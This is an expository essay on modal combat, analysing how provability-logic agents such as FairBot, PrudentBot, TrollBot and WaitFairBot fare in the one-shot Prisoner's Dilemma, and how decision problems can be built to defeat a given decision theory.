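J+ cooperates with FairBot because PA proves that FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot. PA can also prove that J+ cooperates with FairBot, so FairBot cooperates in return and gets 2.

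PrudentBot's move against CooperateBot is □□⊥, so J+'s move against PrudentBot is □□□⊥. PrudentBot's move against J+ is the conjunction of two conditions. The first, □J+(PB), is □□□□⊥. The second is that PA+1 proves that J+ defects against DefectBot. This holds because J+(DB) is □⊥, which PA+1 refutes, so PrudentBot's move is just □□□□⊥.

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Settles on |
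|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J+(FB), i.e. ⊤ | true | true | true | true | true | **C** |
| FB(J+), i.e. ⊤ | true | true | true | true | true | **C** |
| J+(PB), i.e. □□□⊥ | true | true | true | false | false | **D** |
| PB(J+), i.e. □□□□⊥ | true | true | true | true | false | **D** |

So FairBot gets 2 from J+ and PrudentBot gets 1.

J− reverses the order. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, so J−'s formula becomes □(¬□□⊥ → ⊥), which is □□□⊥, and J− defects. FairBot finds no proof that J− cooperates, so it also defects and gets 1. J− cooperates with PrudentBot, as it was built to do. But J− also cooperates with DefectBot, so it fails PrudentBot's test. PrudentBot's move is □□⊥, so it defects.

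| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Settles on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J−(FB), i.e. □□□⊥ | true | true | true | false | false | **D** |
| FB(J−), i.e. □□□□⊥ | true | true | true | true | false | **D** |
| J−(PB), i.e. ⊤ | true | true | true | true | true | **C** |
| PB(J−), i.e. □□⊥ | true | true | false | false | false | **D** |

PrudentBot therefore gets 3 from J−, the judge that favours it, and J− gets 0.

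### In what sense PrudentBot is still an improvement

We can put a number on how much the two judges matter. Suppose the field contains *a* CooperateBots, *b* copies of J+ and *c* copies of J−. It can also contain any number of DefectBots, FairBots, PrudentBots and TrollBots, because PrudentBot and FairBot score the same against all of those. PrudentBot gains 1 point on FairBot from each CooperateBot, loses 1 to each J+ and gains 2 from each J−. Its lead is

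a − b + 2c.

A reader of the 2013 LessWrong post announcing the paper by Barasz and colleagues suggested that PrudentBot will do better than FairBot in any population with CooperateBots. That holds unless there are enough copies of J+ to cancel PrudentBot's gain.

Another defense of PrudentBot is to judge each move by itself, holding fixed how the agent treats everyone else. Since PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, J+ will defect against PrudentBot, and defecting back is the best reply. FairBot's move against J+ is worse by this standard, because J+ was going to cooperate anyway and FairBot could have scored 3 by defecting.

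In the discussion under the post, LaVictoire described two kinds of mistakes that PrudentBot makes. It can end up in mutual defection where mutual cooperation was available, or in mutual cooperation where it could have defected against a cooperator. He thought that both happen only against complicated agents that nobody would realistically submit. J+ produces the first kind. A judge that cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with PrudentBot produces the second. PrudentBot meets this condition, cooperates with the judge and gets 2. A variant of PrudentBot could instead test whether PA+2 proves that the opponent defects against CooperateBot, rather than against DefectBot. This variant still cooperates with PrudentBot, so the judge cooperates with it. But the judge also cooperates with CooperateBot, so the variant defects against the judge and gets 3.

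J− also bears on some practical advice from the same discussion. PrudentBot uses PA+1 to check that its opponent defects against DefectBot. One of the paper's authors said he would probably submit a version that uses PA+N for some large N, since it recognises more potential cooperators and has no simple downside. With N = 2, this version's move against CooperateBot is □□□⊥. It defects, but PA+2 can't prove that it does, because the formula is still true at level 2. J− therefore defects against it, and it gets 1 where the ordinary PrudentBot gets 3. This downside is contrived, since J− exists only to make a point.

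### Three judges and four agents

TrollBot, which cooperates with an opponent if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with DefectBot, makes a third judge. Here is what each of the four basic agents scores against the three:

| | TrollBot | J+ | J− |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **DefectBot** | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **FairBot** | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **PrudentBot** | 1 | 1 | 3 |

DefectBot and PrudentBot have identical rows because TrollBot responds only to how its opponent plays against DefectBot, and J+ and J− respond only to how their opponent plays against CooperateBot. PrudentBot defects against both DefectBot and CooperateBot, so these judges treat it the same way they treat DefectBot. A judge that responds to how its opponent plays against FairBot can treat the two differently, but not necessarily in PrudentBot's favor. If it cooperates when PA proves that its opponent defects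 against FairBot, DefectBot gets 3 from it and PrudentBot gets 1.

No agent can get both J+ and J− to cooperate. J+ cooperates only if the agent provably cooperates with CooperateBot, and J− only if it provably defects. The agent makes only one move against CooperateBot, and PA and PA+2 prove only true statements, so at least one judge will defect. The agent therefore gets at most 3 from one judge and 1 from the other, for a total of 4. PrudentBot and DefectBot get 4, FairBot gets 3, and CooperateBot gets 2.

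An agent can also satisfy neither judge. The version of PrudentBot that uses PA+2 does not satisfy J+ because it defects against CooperateBot, and it does not satisfy J− either, because J− cannot prove that it defects.

TrollBot never cooperates with an unexploitable agent, but letting DefectBot exploit you isn't always enough to win TrollBot over, because PA has to be able to prove that you do. Consider an agent M that cooperates with everyone if PA is consistent:

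M(V) ↔ ¬□⊥.

PA is consistent, so M cooperates with DefectBot and gets 0. TrollBot's move against M is □¬□⊥, meaning that it cooperates if and only if PA proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA doesn't, so TrollBot defects. M also cooperates with TrollBot, so it gets 0 again. CooperateBot makes the same moves as M but gets 2 from TrollBot.

TrollBot does not cooperate with itself, a result Arbital leaves to the reader to work out. TB(TB) is □TB(DB), and TB(DB) is □DB(DB), which is □⊥. So TB(TB) is □□⊥, which is true at levels 0 and 1 and false from level 2 on. FairBot cooperates with its copy because its formula refers back to the match it is playing, so Löb's theorem applies. TrollBot's formula refers only to its match with DefectBot, in which it defects.

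### Judges as patrons

TrollBot looks purely destructive, but the LessWrong post *Reframing acausal trolling as acausal patronage* offers a more sympathetic reading. The post treats cooperation as paying a cost to bring someone else a larger benefit. ("Acausal" refers to dealings between parties that can predict each other but don't communicate.) The payoffs here fit that description exactly. Start both players at 1 point. Cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2:

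score = 1 − (1 if the agent cooperates) + (2 if its opponent cooperates).

PrudentBot cooperates with agents that will cooperate with it and whose cooperation is conditional. TrollBot cooperates with agents that cooperate with DefectBot. The post compares this to a government subsidising solar panels, where a third party offers money to change someone else's decision. PrudentBot rewards agents for defecting against DefectBot and TrollBot rewards them for cooperating with it, so no agent can get both to cooperate.

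J+ likewise rewards agents that cooperate with CooperateBot. Such an agent gives up 1 point against CooperateBot and gains 2 because J+ cooperates with it. FairBot then loses 1 of those 2 points by cooperating with J+, even though J+ would cooperate with it anyway. In a field of one CooperateBot and one J+, FairBot and PrudentBot therefore tie at 4 points each. TrollBot scores 5 because it cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against J+.

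### Reacting to code and reacting to conduct

J+, J− and TrollBot react to how an agent treats someone else, whereas ServantOfX, which cooperates only with X, reacts to the agent's text. Duclaux and colleagues wrote two programs that punish an opponent for its text, as part of their library of computer-checked matches. DupocTrollBot defects only against the exact text of DupocBot, a version of FairBot with a limit on proof length. CupodTrollBot does the same to CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects.

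The same library has programs that respond to how their opponents play against other programs. TitForTatBot cooperates if its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot, so it is J+ with a simulation in place of a proof. OBot cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot. DBot defects against exactly those opponents that cooperate with DefectBot. TitForTatBot and DupocBot cooperate with each other, as J+ and FairBot do. But OBot exploits TitForTatBot. TitForTatBot cooperates because OBot cooperates with CooperateBot, but OBot defects because TitForTatBot defects against DefectBot.

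If an opponent defects only against the exact text of X, a player can add a blank line to X and avoid the punishment without losing any points. Rewording PrudentBot won't help it against J+, because J+ punishes it for defecting against CooperateBot. PrudentBot would have to cooperate with CooperateBot, which loses it a point in that match. Rewards for exact text are harder to get than rewards for behavior. A rival must submit X's own text to be rewarded by ServantOfX, but any agent can be rewarded by J+ for cooperating with CooperateBot.

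Modal agents can react only to what their opponents do, so they can't punish one agent for an action without punishing every other agent that does the same. TrollBot can't punish PrudentBot for defecting against DefectBot without also punishing FairBot, DefectBot and itself, because they all defect against DefectBot too.

Reacting to code also causes a difficulty when programs have limited time to search for proofs. CupodTrollBot cooperates with DupocBot because its search for a proof that DupocBot is CupodBot fails. DupocBot cooperates only if it can prove, within its own limit, that CupodTrollBot will cooperate, which requires proving that a search of the same length fails. Duclaux and colleagues could not settle whether such a short proof exists, so whether DupocBot cooperates remains an open question.

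### A ladder of copiers

The judges so far look at conduct toward very simple agents. In the 2013 discussion of Barasz and colleagues' paper, a reader proposed a whole family of judges, each of which looks at conduct toward the one before. The reader called them PsTitTatBots, for "pseudo tit-for-tat". Tit-for-tat is a well-known strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that copies the opponent's previous move. In a one-shot game there is no previous move, so these programs simulate one:

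- PsTitTatBot[0] is CooperateBot.
- PsTitTatBot[N] simulates its opponent playing against PsTitTatBot[N−1], and makes the move that the opponent made there.

PsTitTatBot[1] copies what its opponent does to CooperateBot, so it is another version of J+. PsTitTatBot[2] copies what its opponent does to PsTitTatBot[1], and each later agent in the series copies what its opponent does to the agent before it.

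PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot and gets 3. PsTitTatBot[1] copies that defection, so PrudentBot defects against it too. PsTitTatBot[2] copies *that* defection, and the pattern continues all the way up. Here is how PrudentBot compares with some other strategies over the first six rungs:

| Strategy | N = 0 | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 4 | N = 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **8** |
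| **Cooperate when N is odd, defect when N is even** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | **9** |
| **Defect only at N = 0** | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | **11** |
| **Always cooperate** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | **12** |
| **Defect only at N = 5** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | **13** |

Cooperating at any rung below the top costs 1 point there and brings in 2 at the next rung, for a net gain of 1. Cooperating at the top rung costs 1 and brings in nothing, because no PsTitTatBot[6] is around to copy it. An agent that defects throughout gets 8, so its total changes to

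8 + (number of times it cooperates from N = 0 to 4) − (1 if it cooperates at N = 5).

The maximum is 13, which an agent gets by cooperating everywhere except at the top. The only pattern that does worse than PrudentBot's is cooperating at the top and nowhere else.

PrudentBot does poorly because it both exploits CooperateBot and is unexploitable. Once an agent defects at one rung, the opponent at the next rung defects against it. An unexploitable agent must then defect there too, and at every rung above. So if it takes the extra point from CooperateBot, it ends up in mutual defection with all the others. FairBot is also unexploitable, but it forgoes the extra point, cooperates at every rung and gets 12.

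### How many copiers are there?

LaVictoire agreed that the ladder was a good example of agents punishing PrudentBot for playing correctly against others. He was still content to defect against all of them, unless he expected the higher rungs to be more common than CooperateBots, which he thought occurred naturally. His threshold is exactly right for a choice between PrudentBot and always cooperating. Compared with always cooperating, PrudentBot gains 1 point against each CooperateBot and loses 1 against each higher PsTitTatBot. With one program at each rung, it gains 1 and loses 5, which accounts for the gap between 8 and 12.

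There are more than two options, though. The reader who had proposed the ladder accepted that it is best to defect against CooperateBot, but thought it far from clear what to do against PsTitTatBot[630]. A program playing PsTitTatBot[630] should take seriously the possibility that it is in a simulation that PsTitTatBot[631] is running to decide its own move. If so, defecting gains the program nothing and makes PsTitTatBot[631] defect. The reader also saw that someone who expects to meet PsTitTatBot[1000] in particular needs only to cooperate with PsTitTatBot[999].

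By the same arithmetic, cooperating at rung N scores more than defecting whenever rung N+1 is more than half as common as rung N. An agent that knows the frequencies can apply this rule one rung at a time. It might defect against CooperateBot because CooperateBots are very common, accept losing a point or two against the few PsTitTatBot[1]s, and cooperate with the rest. Other readers proposed this strategy and the odd-and-even one, and noted that the results depend on the payoffs and the number of opponents of each kind. One objected that neither strategy would last, because PsTitTatBots would multiply in a population that used either one. PsTitTatBot[1], for instance, gets 3 points from both.

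The proposer of the ladder also considered a game in which one player chooses N and the other chooses any program, and reported that some of its Nash equilibria have complete mutual cooperation. The half-as-common rule shows how to build one. The first player chooses N at random, with each rung at least half as likely as the one below. There can be no highest rung, because the second player would defect there. Under these conditions, the second player can't gain by defecting at any rung. If the second player always cooperates, the first player gets 2 whatever N is, and has no reason to change either.

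Another commenter thought an agent needs to recognise programs that *other* programs simulate, not PsTitTatBots specifically. The example was a pair called BabyBear and MamaBear. BabyBear can be any program, and MamaBear cooperates with you if and only if you cooperate with BabyBear. If BabyBear is DefectBot, MamaBear is in effect TrollBot; if BabyBear is CooperateBot, MamaBear is in effect J+; and each PsTitTatBot is BabyBear to the next one up. If BabyBear's move doesn't depend on yours, cooperating with it loses you 1 point each time you meet one and gains you 2 each time you meet a MamaBear, so it raises your total score if there is more than one MamaBear for every two BabyBears. The commenter called that ratio an empirical question, and an agent can't work it out from either program's source code.

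## Limits that do not depend on punishment for treating others

PrudentBot scores low against J+ because J+ reacts to how PrudentBot treats CooperateBot. Even if we ignore losses of this kind, no modal agent makes the right move in every match. LaVictoire gave two reasons for this in the LessWrong post announcing the paper by Barasz and colleagues. An opponent can imitate another agent so closely that no modal agent can tell them apart, and an opponent can take too long to show what it will do. A reader of the post then found a third reason, which has the shortest proof.

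### Opponents that reward a provable move

The reader's example is UnfairBot, which is FairBot with the opponent's move reversed. It cooperates with X if PA proves that X *defects* against it:

- UB(X) ↔ □¬X(UB)

UnfairBot looks only at its own match with X, as FairBot does, so it isn't a judge. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so UnfairBot cooperates with it and DefectBot gets 3. UnfairBot defects against CooperateBot, which gets 0.

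An ideal player would provably cooperate with FairBot and provably defect against UnfairBot, scoring 2 and 3 respectively. But no modal agent gets both to cooperate.

To see why, suppose for a moment that PA is inconsistent. Then it proves everything, and every boxed statement is true. A modal agent's formula mentions its opponent's moves only inside boxes, so the formula now has the same value whoever the opponent is. In particular, X makes the same move against FairBot as against UnfairBot. PA can follow this reasoning, so for every modal agent X it proves

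□⊥ → (X(FB) ↔ X(UB)).

If FairBot and UnfairBot both cooperate with X, then PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot and defects against UnfairBot. Because these two moves differ, PA can also prove ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out.

In a level table, the conflict is at level 0, where X has no information about its opponent and must make the same move against both FairBot and UnfairBot. FairBot cooperates only if X(FB) is true at every level, and UnfairBot only if X(UB) is false at every level. A reply under the post drew the more general conclusion that if PA proves that a modal agent cooperates with one opponent, PA can't prove that it defects against another. The only move PA can prove a modal agent makes is the one it makes at level 0.

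For FairBot and PrudentBot that move is cooperation, so UnfairBot never gets its proof. Here is FairBot's match with it, and PrudentBot's is the same at every level:

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Settles on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UB(FB) | true | false | false | false | **D** |
| FB(UB) | true | true | false | false | **D** |

The scores below include a program that isn't modal. Call it R. It cooperates if its opponent's text is exactly FairBot's, and defects otherwise.

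| | FairBot | UnfairBot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **DefectBot** | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| **PrudentBot** | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| **R** | 2 | 3 | 5 |

No modal agent can beat DefectBot's total of 4 against FairBot and UnfairBot. An agent that gets UnfairBot to cooperate scores 3 against it and at most 1 against FairBot. An agent that gets FairBot to cooperate scores 2 against it and at most 1 against UnfairBot. R, which is not a modal agent, scores 5 because PA can prove both of R's moves just by comparing two pieces of text.

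R also shows how this obstacle differs from the judge argument. Doing best against both J+ and J− requires opposite moves against the same agent, CooperateBot, so no program of any kind can do it. Doing best against both FairBot and UnfairBot requires different moves in different matches. Those requirements don't contradict each other, and modal agents fail to meet both because of how they decide.

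Another reader proposed TrollDetector, a program meant to meet both demands without reading its opponent's text. It tests its opponent against DefectBot and does the opposite of the opponent's move. UnfairBot cooperates with DefectBot, so TrollDetector defects against UnfairBot, and UnfairBot cooperates. FairBot defects against DefectBot, so TrollDetector cooperates with FairBot, but FairBot doesn't cooperate back. FairBot's move against DefectBot is □⊥, so TrollDetector's move against FairBot is ¬□⊥. PA can't prove that, so FairBot defects and TrollDetector gets 0. The reply under the post was that TrollDetector isn't a modal agent. That is true if it runs its opponent directly, but running the opponent doesn't help, because FairBot and UnfairBot would both cooperate with everyone if PA were inconsistent, and PA can't rule that case out.

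### Predictions without an opponent

The same argument works for an agent that is alone in its universe, with no opponent and no third party. Suppose the agent either takes action *a* or doesn't:

- Universe 1 has a good outcome if and only if PA proves that the agent takes *a*.
- Universe 2 has a good outcome if and only if PA proves that the agent doesn't take *a*.

An agent that always takes *a* wins in Universe 1, and one that never takes *a* wins in Universe 2, but no modal agent wins in both. If PA were inconsistent, a modal agent would take the same action in both universes, so PA can't prove that its actions differ.

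The difficulty arises because the outcome depends on what PA proves the agent does, rather than on what the agent does. If it depended on the agent's actual choice, a modal agent could win in both universes by taking *a* exactly when PA proves that "the agent takes *a*" and "the outcome is good" are equivalent. In Universe 1 they would be equivalent by definition, so the agent would take *a*. In Universe 2 each would be the negation of the other, so PA could prove them equivalent only by proving a contradiction, and the agent wouldn't take *a*. But PA can't prove that the agent doesn't take *a* there, because that depends on PA's consistency, so this agent loses in the original Universe 2.

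PA+1 *can* prove it, which suggests giving the universes a stronger theory to predict with. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* discusses modal UDT, an agent that searches for proofs about what its actions lead to. A comment on that post suggests that a modal agent can win in both universes if they use PA+100. This is wrong if both universes use the same theory. PA+100 proves that the agent takes *a* exactly when the agent takes *a* at every level from 100 upwards. Up to and including level 100, there are no levels to check, so the outcome is good in both universes whatever the agent does. The agent's action at level 100 depends only on the levels below, which are identical, so it takes the same action in both universes at level 100, although one of them needed a different action.

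Unequal predictors can remove the obstacle in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Let UnfairBot keep searching in PA while FairBot searches in PA+2, and consider this modal agent:

H(V) ↔ ¬□□⊥ ∧ □V(CB).

UnfairBot's move against CooperateBot is □⊥, so H's move against UnfairBot is ¬□□⊥ ∧ □□⊥. This is a contradiction, so PA proves that H defects. The stronger FairBot provably cooperates with CooperateBot, so H's move against it reduces to ¬□□⊥, which is an axiom of PA+2. Both opponents therefore cooperate, and H gets the full 5 points. A gap of one step between the theories would not be enough, because H would already have to treat the two opponents differently at level 1, and at level 0 they both cooperate with everyone. H is still a narrow solution, because the ordinary FairBot can't prove that H cooperates, so it defects and H gets 0.

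Giving the agent a stronger theory PA+n doesn't remove the limit, because if PA is inconsistent, so is every PA+n. Letting the agent's formula quantify over agents doesn't help either, as long as every mention of the opponent stays inside a box, because an inconsistent PA would make all those boxed statements true as well.

### An imitation of FairBot

JustBot, from the paper by Barasz and colleagues, cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot:

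- JB(X) ↔ □X(FB)

The right-hand side is FairBot's formula, so FairBot and JustBot make the same move against every opponent, and PA can prove this. FairBot's code refers to itself by quining, whereas JustBot's code can include a copy of FairBot's text because FairBot is a different program.

JustBot therefore never checks how X treats JustBot. R exploits this by cooperating only with FairBot's exact text. PA proves that R cooperates with FairBot, so JustBot cooperates with R. R defects and gets 3, while JustBot gets 0. FairBot also cooperates with R, but R cooperates in return.

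No modal agent can do what R does. Modal agents respond only to behaviour, so they make the same move against JustBot as against FairBot. If a modal agent defects against JustBot, it also defects against FairBot, so JustBot has no proof that would lead it to cooperate. Every modal agent scores the same against JustBot as against FairBot, so it never scores more than 2.

The lost point matters to someone choosing among all programs, but not to someone looking for the best modal agent, because PrudentBot already gets 2 from JustBot and no modal agent gets more. JustBot has the form of a judge, with FairBot as the third agent, but it creates a different problem. The judge argument starts with two agents that behave differently and builds an opponent that treats them differently. Here the two agents behave identically, and modal agents cannot treat them differently even when doing so would raise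 their score.

A stronger proof system does not help an agent tell FairBot from JustBot, because PA already proves that the two make the same moves, and every PA+n proves everything PA does. R can tell them apart by reading their source code, but like CliqueBot it depends on the exact wording of the code, so it defects against a reworded FairBot.

Quantifying over agents works better. Barasz and colleagues suggest studying an agent that cooperates with Y if some formal system proves that Y cooperates with it and that, if another system is consistent, Y is unexploitable. One version simple enough to check is the agent Q, which cooperates with Y if PA proves both that Y cooperates with Q and that, if PA is consistent, no program that always halts can exploit Y.

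FairBot passes the test for exploitability. If it cooperated with a halting program that defected against it, PA would prove both that the program cooperates and, by following its run step by step, that it defects, so PA would be inconsistent. PA can carry out this argument, which leaves only the usual Löbian circle between Q and FairBot, and they cooperate.

JustBot fails the test, because R always halts and exploits it. PA proves no falsehoods, so it never proves JustBot safe, and Q defects. JustBot still cooperates with Q, because PA proves that Q cooperates with FairBot. So Q gets 3 from JustBot and 2 from FairBot, as R does, but unlike R it also cooperates with reworded copies of FairBot. Q can tell JustBot from FairBot because its test covers how other programs might treat its opponent, and those programs can react to the opponent's text. Barasz and colleagues leave open whether there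 is a tractable way to study such agents in general. LaVictoire expected quantifiers to remove the obstacles known at the time, but warned that they might introduce new ones.

### Opponents that wait

PrudentBot sometimes loses a point because its theory is one step too weak. A comment under *Is there only one FairBot?* describes an unexploitable agent that cooperates if PA proves *that PA proves* that its opponent cooperates. This agent cooperates with FairBot. It cooperates with DefectBot only if □□⊥ holds, so it defects, but proving this takes PA+2. PrudentBot searches in PA+1, finds no proof, and defects, and both players get 1. Barasz and colleagues found that PrudentBots of different strengths can fail to cooperate in the same way. One that looks for a proof of cooperation in PA and a proof of defection against DefectBot in PA+1 fails to cooperate with one that uses PA+1 and PA+2 respectively.

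A stronger theory fixes both cases. A PrudentBot that uses PA and PA+100 cooperates even with one that uses PA+99 and PA+1000. But there is a family of opponents for which no fixed strength is enough.

For each number k, WaitFairBot (WFBₖ) cooperates with X if PA+k is consistent and PA+k proves that X cooperates. As before, Aₙ is the axiom that PA+n adds to PA, so Aₖ₊₁ says that PA+k is consistent:

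WFBₖ(X) ↔ Aₖ₊₁ ∧ □(Aₖ → X(WFBₖ)).

Although PA+k is consistent, requiring its consistency keeps PA+k from proving that WFBₖ cooperates with anyone, even CooperateBot. In a level table, WFBₖ defects against every opponent at levels 0 through k. At each later level, it cooperates if X's move was C at every level from k through the previous one.

FairBot fails against WFB₁:

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Settles on |
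|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WFB₁(FB) | false | false | false | false | **D** |
| FB(WFB₁) | true | false | false | false | **D** |

FairBot's formula is a single box, so WFB₁'s defection at level 0 makes the formula false at every later level, and FairBot defects at those levels. WFB₁ starts checking FairBot's move at level 1, finds a defection, and never cooperates.

A FairBot that searches in PA+2 ignores what its opponent does at levels 0 and 1. Its formula is □(A₂ → X(FB′)), where FB′ is the agent itself:

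| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Settles on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WFB₁(FB′) | false | false | true | true | **C** |
| FB′(WFB₁) | true | true | true | true | **C** |

FB′ starts checking after WFB₁ has finished waiting. In general, a FairBot that searches in PA+n cooperates with WFBₖ exactly when n > k. The player who submits it has to choose n in advance, so it will not cooperate with any WFBₖ for which k ≥ n.

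Barasz and colleagues state that no modal agent that defects against DefectBot reaches mutual cooperation with WFBₖ once k is large enough. They left out the proof because it had grown too long for the paper, and give a hint in a footnote. With levels it takes only a few steps:

1. Let X be a modal agent that defects against DefectBot. X's move in that match settles by some level n, so X(DB) is false at every level from n upwards. Choose any k that is at least n.
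2. From level 0 to level k, WFBₖ defects against everyone, just as DefectBot does.
3. X's move at a level depends only on its opponent's moves at lower levels. Up to and including level k, X therefore treats WFBₖ exactly as it treats DefectBot. At level k, that means X defects.
4. WFBₖ cooperates only if X cooperates at every level from k upwards. X has already failed at level k, so WFBₖ defects at every later level too.
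5. WFBₖ therefore defects against X at *every* level, and X gets at most 1.

If X considers only how its opponent plays against X, it finds only defection, so it defects, as it does against DefectBot, and gets 1. An agent that also considers how its opponent plays against third parties can do worse. For example, an agent that cooperates unless PA proves that its opponent defects against CooperateBot will defect against DefectBot. But WFBₖ ends up cooperating with CooperateBot, so PA has no such proof about WFBₖ, and the agent cooperates with it and gets 0.

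CooperateBot gets 2 from every WFBₖ, so mutual cooperation with each of them is possible. A modal agent can avoid the problem only by cooperating with DefectBot, which lowers its score in that game by one point.

TrollBot presented X with the same choice, but TrollBot defects because X defects against DefectBot, whereas WFBₖ's move doesn't depend on how X treats DefectBot. X loses out because WFBₖ acts like DefectBot for longer than X can wait. The same TrollBot works against every agent, but deeper modal agents require a WaitFairBot with a larger k. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* uses the same weakness in Matching Pennies, where a version of PerseveranceBot wins by adjusting its move for longer than its opponents do.

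### Whether to trust what you can't predict

DefectBot and WFBₖ look the same for a long time, and an agent can't solve this problem by cooperating whenever it can't work out what its opponent will do. A reader of the LessWrong post suggested something similar, cooperating by default with very long programs, and the reply pointed to WaitFairBot and a companion called WaitDefectBot. For any modal agent, there is a pair of this kind that it can't tell apart in time, although it should cooperate with one and defect against the other. Cooperating by default would also reward programs that make themselves unpredictable and then defect.

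The reader answered that the alternative amounts to defecting against anyone sufficiently smarter than you, but a powerful agent can still be easy to predict in a particular match. The example in the thread is ToughButFairBot, which searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates or a proof that its opponent defects, using stronger and stronger theories up to a high limit. Predicting its move against every opponent would take a very strong theory. But it acts on the first proof it finds, so FairBot and PrudentBot can both prove early on that it will cooperate with them, and they cooperate in return. WFBₖ loses their cooperation because it waits even when it could have answered at once.

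### Searching without a fixed limit

One reader proposed searching for proofs in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. The reply was that this would be even better in practice, but modal formulas can't express it. ZFC proves the consistency of PA+n for every n, so a FairBot that searches in ZFC isn't limited to a fixed n that a large enough k in WFBₖ could exceed.

Löb's theorem shows that this FairBot and WFBₖ cooperate with each other for every k. Let *f* be the statement that ZFC proves WFBₖ cooperates with this FairBot, which is the FairBot's condition for cooperating. Suppose PA proves *f*. ZFC can verify that proof, so ZFC proves that PA+k proves the FairBot cooperates. ZFC also proves that PA+k is consistent. Those are WFBₖ's two conditions, so ZFC proves that WFBₖ cooperates, which is *f*. PA can formalize this argument, so it proves □*f* → *f*. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves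 *f*, and both agents cooperate. The same argument works for an agent that cooperates if *some* PA+n proves its opponent cooperates, with no limit on n. Here it helps to quantify over theories rather than agents.

The same obstacle recurs for the ZFC FairBot with a different opponent. This opponent cooperates with a program X only if ZFC is consistent and PA, with the consistency of ZFC as an extra axiom, proves that X cooperates. ZFC can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that this opponent cooperates with anyone. The ZFC FairBot therefore defects, and so does the opponent.

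Reading the source code helps only against waiting programs whose text the agent recognises. For programs with a limit on proof length, a longer search serves the same purpose as a stronger theory. *Yet more modal combat* points out that a search with a much higher limit can check every short proof and so prove that a shorter search finds nothing. But the programmer must still set some limit, and an opponent can wait beyond it.

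*Infinite Modal Combat* (Kramár, 2015) considers the more drastic change of letting agents refer to one another in endless chains, instead of only to agents of lower rank. Some of these agents turn out to be equivalent to ordinary modal agents. Others are hard to evaluate. One cooperates with its copy only if PA can prove the Collatz conjecture, which says that every positive integer eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd.

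The ideal agent would have no limit on depth. It would eventually settle on cooperation if, and only if, its opponent does. Kramár calls this agent TailBot and proves that it can't exist in a framework where every match has an outcome. If TailBot could cooperate on this condition, another agent, EpimenidesBot, could defect on the same condition and cooperate otherwise. Two copies of EpimenidesBot always make the same move. If they settled on cooperation, each would have to defect, and if they settled on defection, each would have to cooperate, so their match would never settle on an outcome.

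## Decision problems built to defeat a given decision theory

Most of the obstacles so far come from an opponent, but a lone player choosing between boxes can also face an obstacle. A decision theory is a general rule for choosing among actions. Whoever fills the boxes can work out what a particular theory would choose, then fill them so that its followers do worse than followers of a simple rival theory. This works even if every player faces the same boxes with the same contents.

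### Newcomb's problem with a fixed simulation

The construction starts from Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor named Omega offers two boxes. Box A contains $1,000. Box B contains $1 million if Omega predicted that the player would take only Box B, and nothing if it predicted that the player would take both. Decision theories disagree about what to do:

- Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the action that causes the best result. The contents are already fixed and Box A adds $1,000 either way, so CDT takes both boxes.
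- Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the action that gives the player most reason to expect a good result. Players who take only Box B usually find $1 million in it, so EDT takes only Box B.
- Timeless decision theory (TDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed, also takes only Box B. A TDT agent treats its choice as fixing the output of every computation equivalent to its own, including Omega's simulation of it.

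A contributor to LessWrong changed whom Omega simulates. In the new version, Omega tells every player that it has simulated a *TDT agent* facing this same problem. Omega put $1 million in Box B if the simulated agent took only Box B, and nothing if it took both. Box A always contains $1,000.

A TDT agent reasons as it did before. If it takes both boxes, so does the simulated agent, and Box B is empty, so it takes only Box B and gets $1 million. The simulated agent has made the same choice, which means Box B is full whichever agent is choosing. A CDT agent takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000, and so does an EDT agent that understands this reasoning. If Box A held just under $1 million, they would get almost twice as much as the TDT agent.

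The post contrasts this with a problem it calls Discrimination, in which Box B is empty if Omega detects that the player runs TDT and contains $1 million otherwise. In the simulation problem, the boxes are the same for everyone, and the TDT agent gets less only because it leaves Box A behind.

This version doesn't defeat every theory. If Omega simulates a CDT agent instead, that agent takes both boxes and Box B is empty. Every player then takes both boxes and gets $1,000, so CDT does as well as its rivals. A problem that can be adapted to defeat any given theory has to reward players for differing from the simulated agent.

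### The general recipe

One of Barasz's co-authors later made this precise in provability logic. In the simplest case, there are two actions and two outcomes. Let *a* mean that the agent takes action 1, and *u* that it gets the better outcome. A decision problem is a formula P(a) that specifies when the agent gets the better outcome. A decision theory is a formula T(u) that specifies when the agent takes action 1. T(u) must be fully modalized, which means that *u* appears only inside boxes.

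Combining the two formulas gives A ↔ T(P(A)), where A is the statement that the agent takes action 1. This equation has exactly one solution by the theorem of de Jongh and Sambin, so every theory yields a definite action on every problem.

Here is how to defeat a theory T:

1. Work out what T does when the outcome is always the worse one. Call this B, so that B ↔ T(⊥).
2. Give the better outcome to any agent whose action differs from B: P(a) ↔ ¬(a ↔ B).
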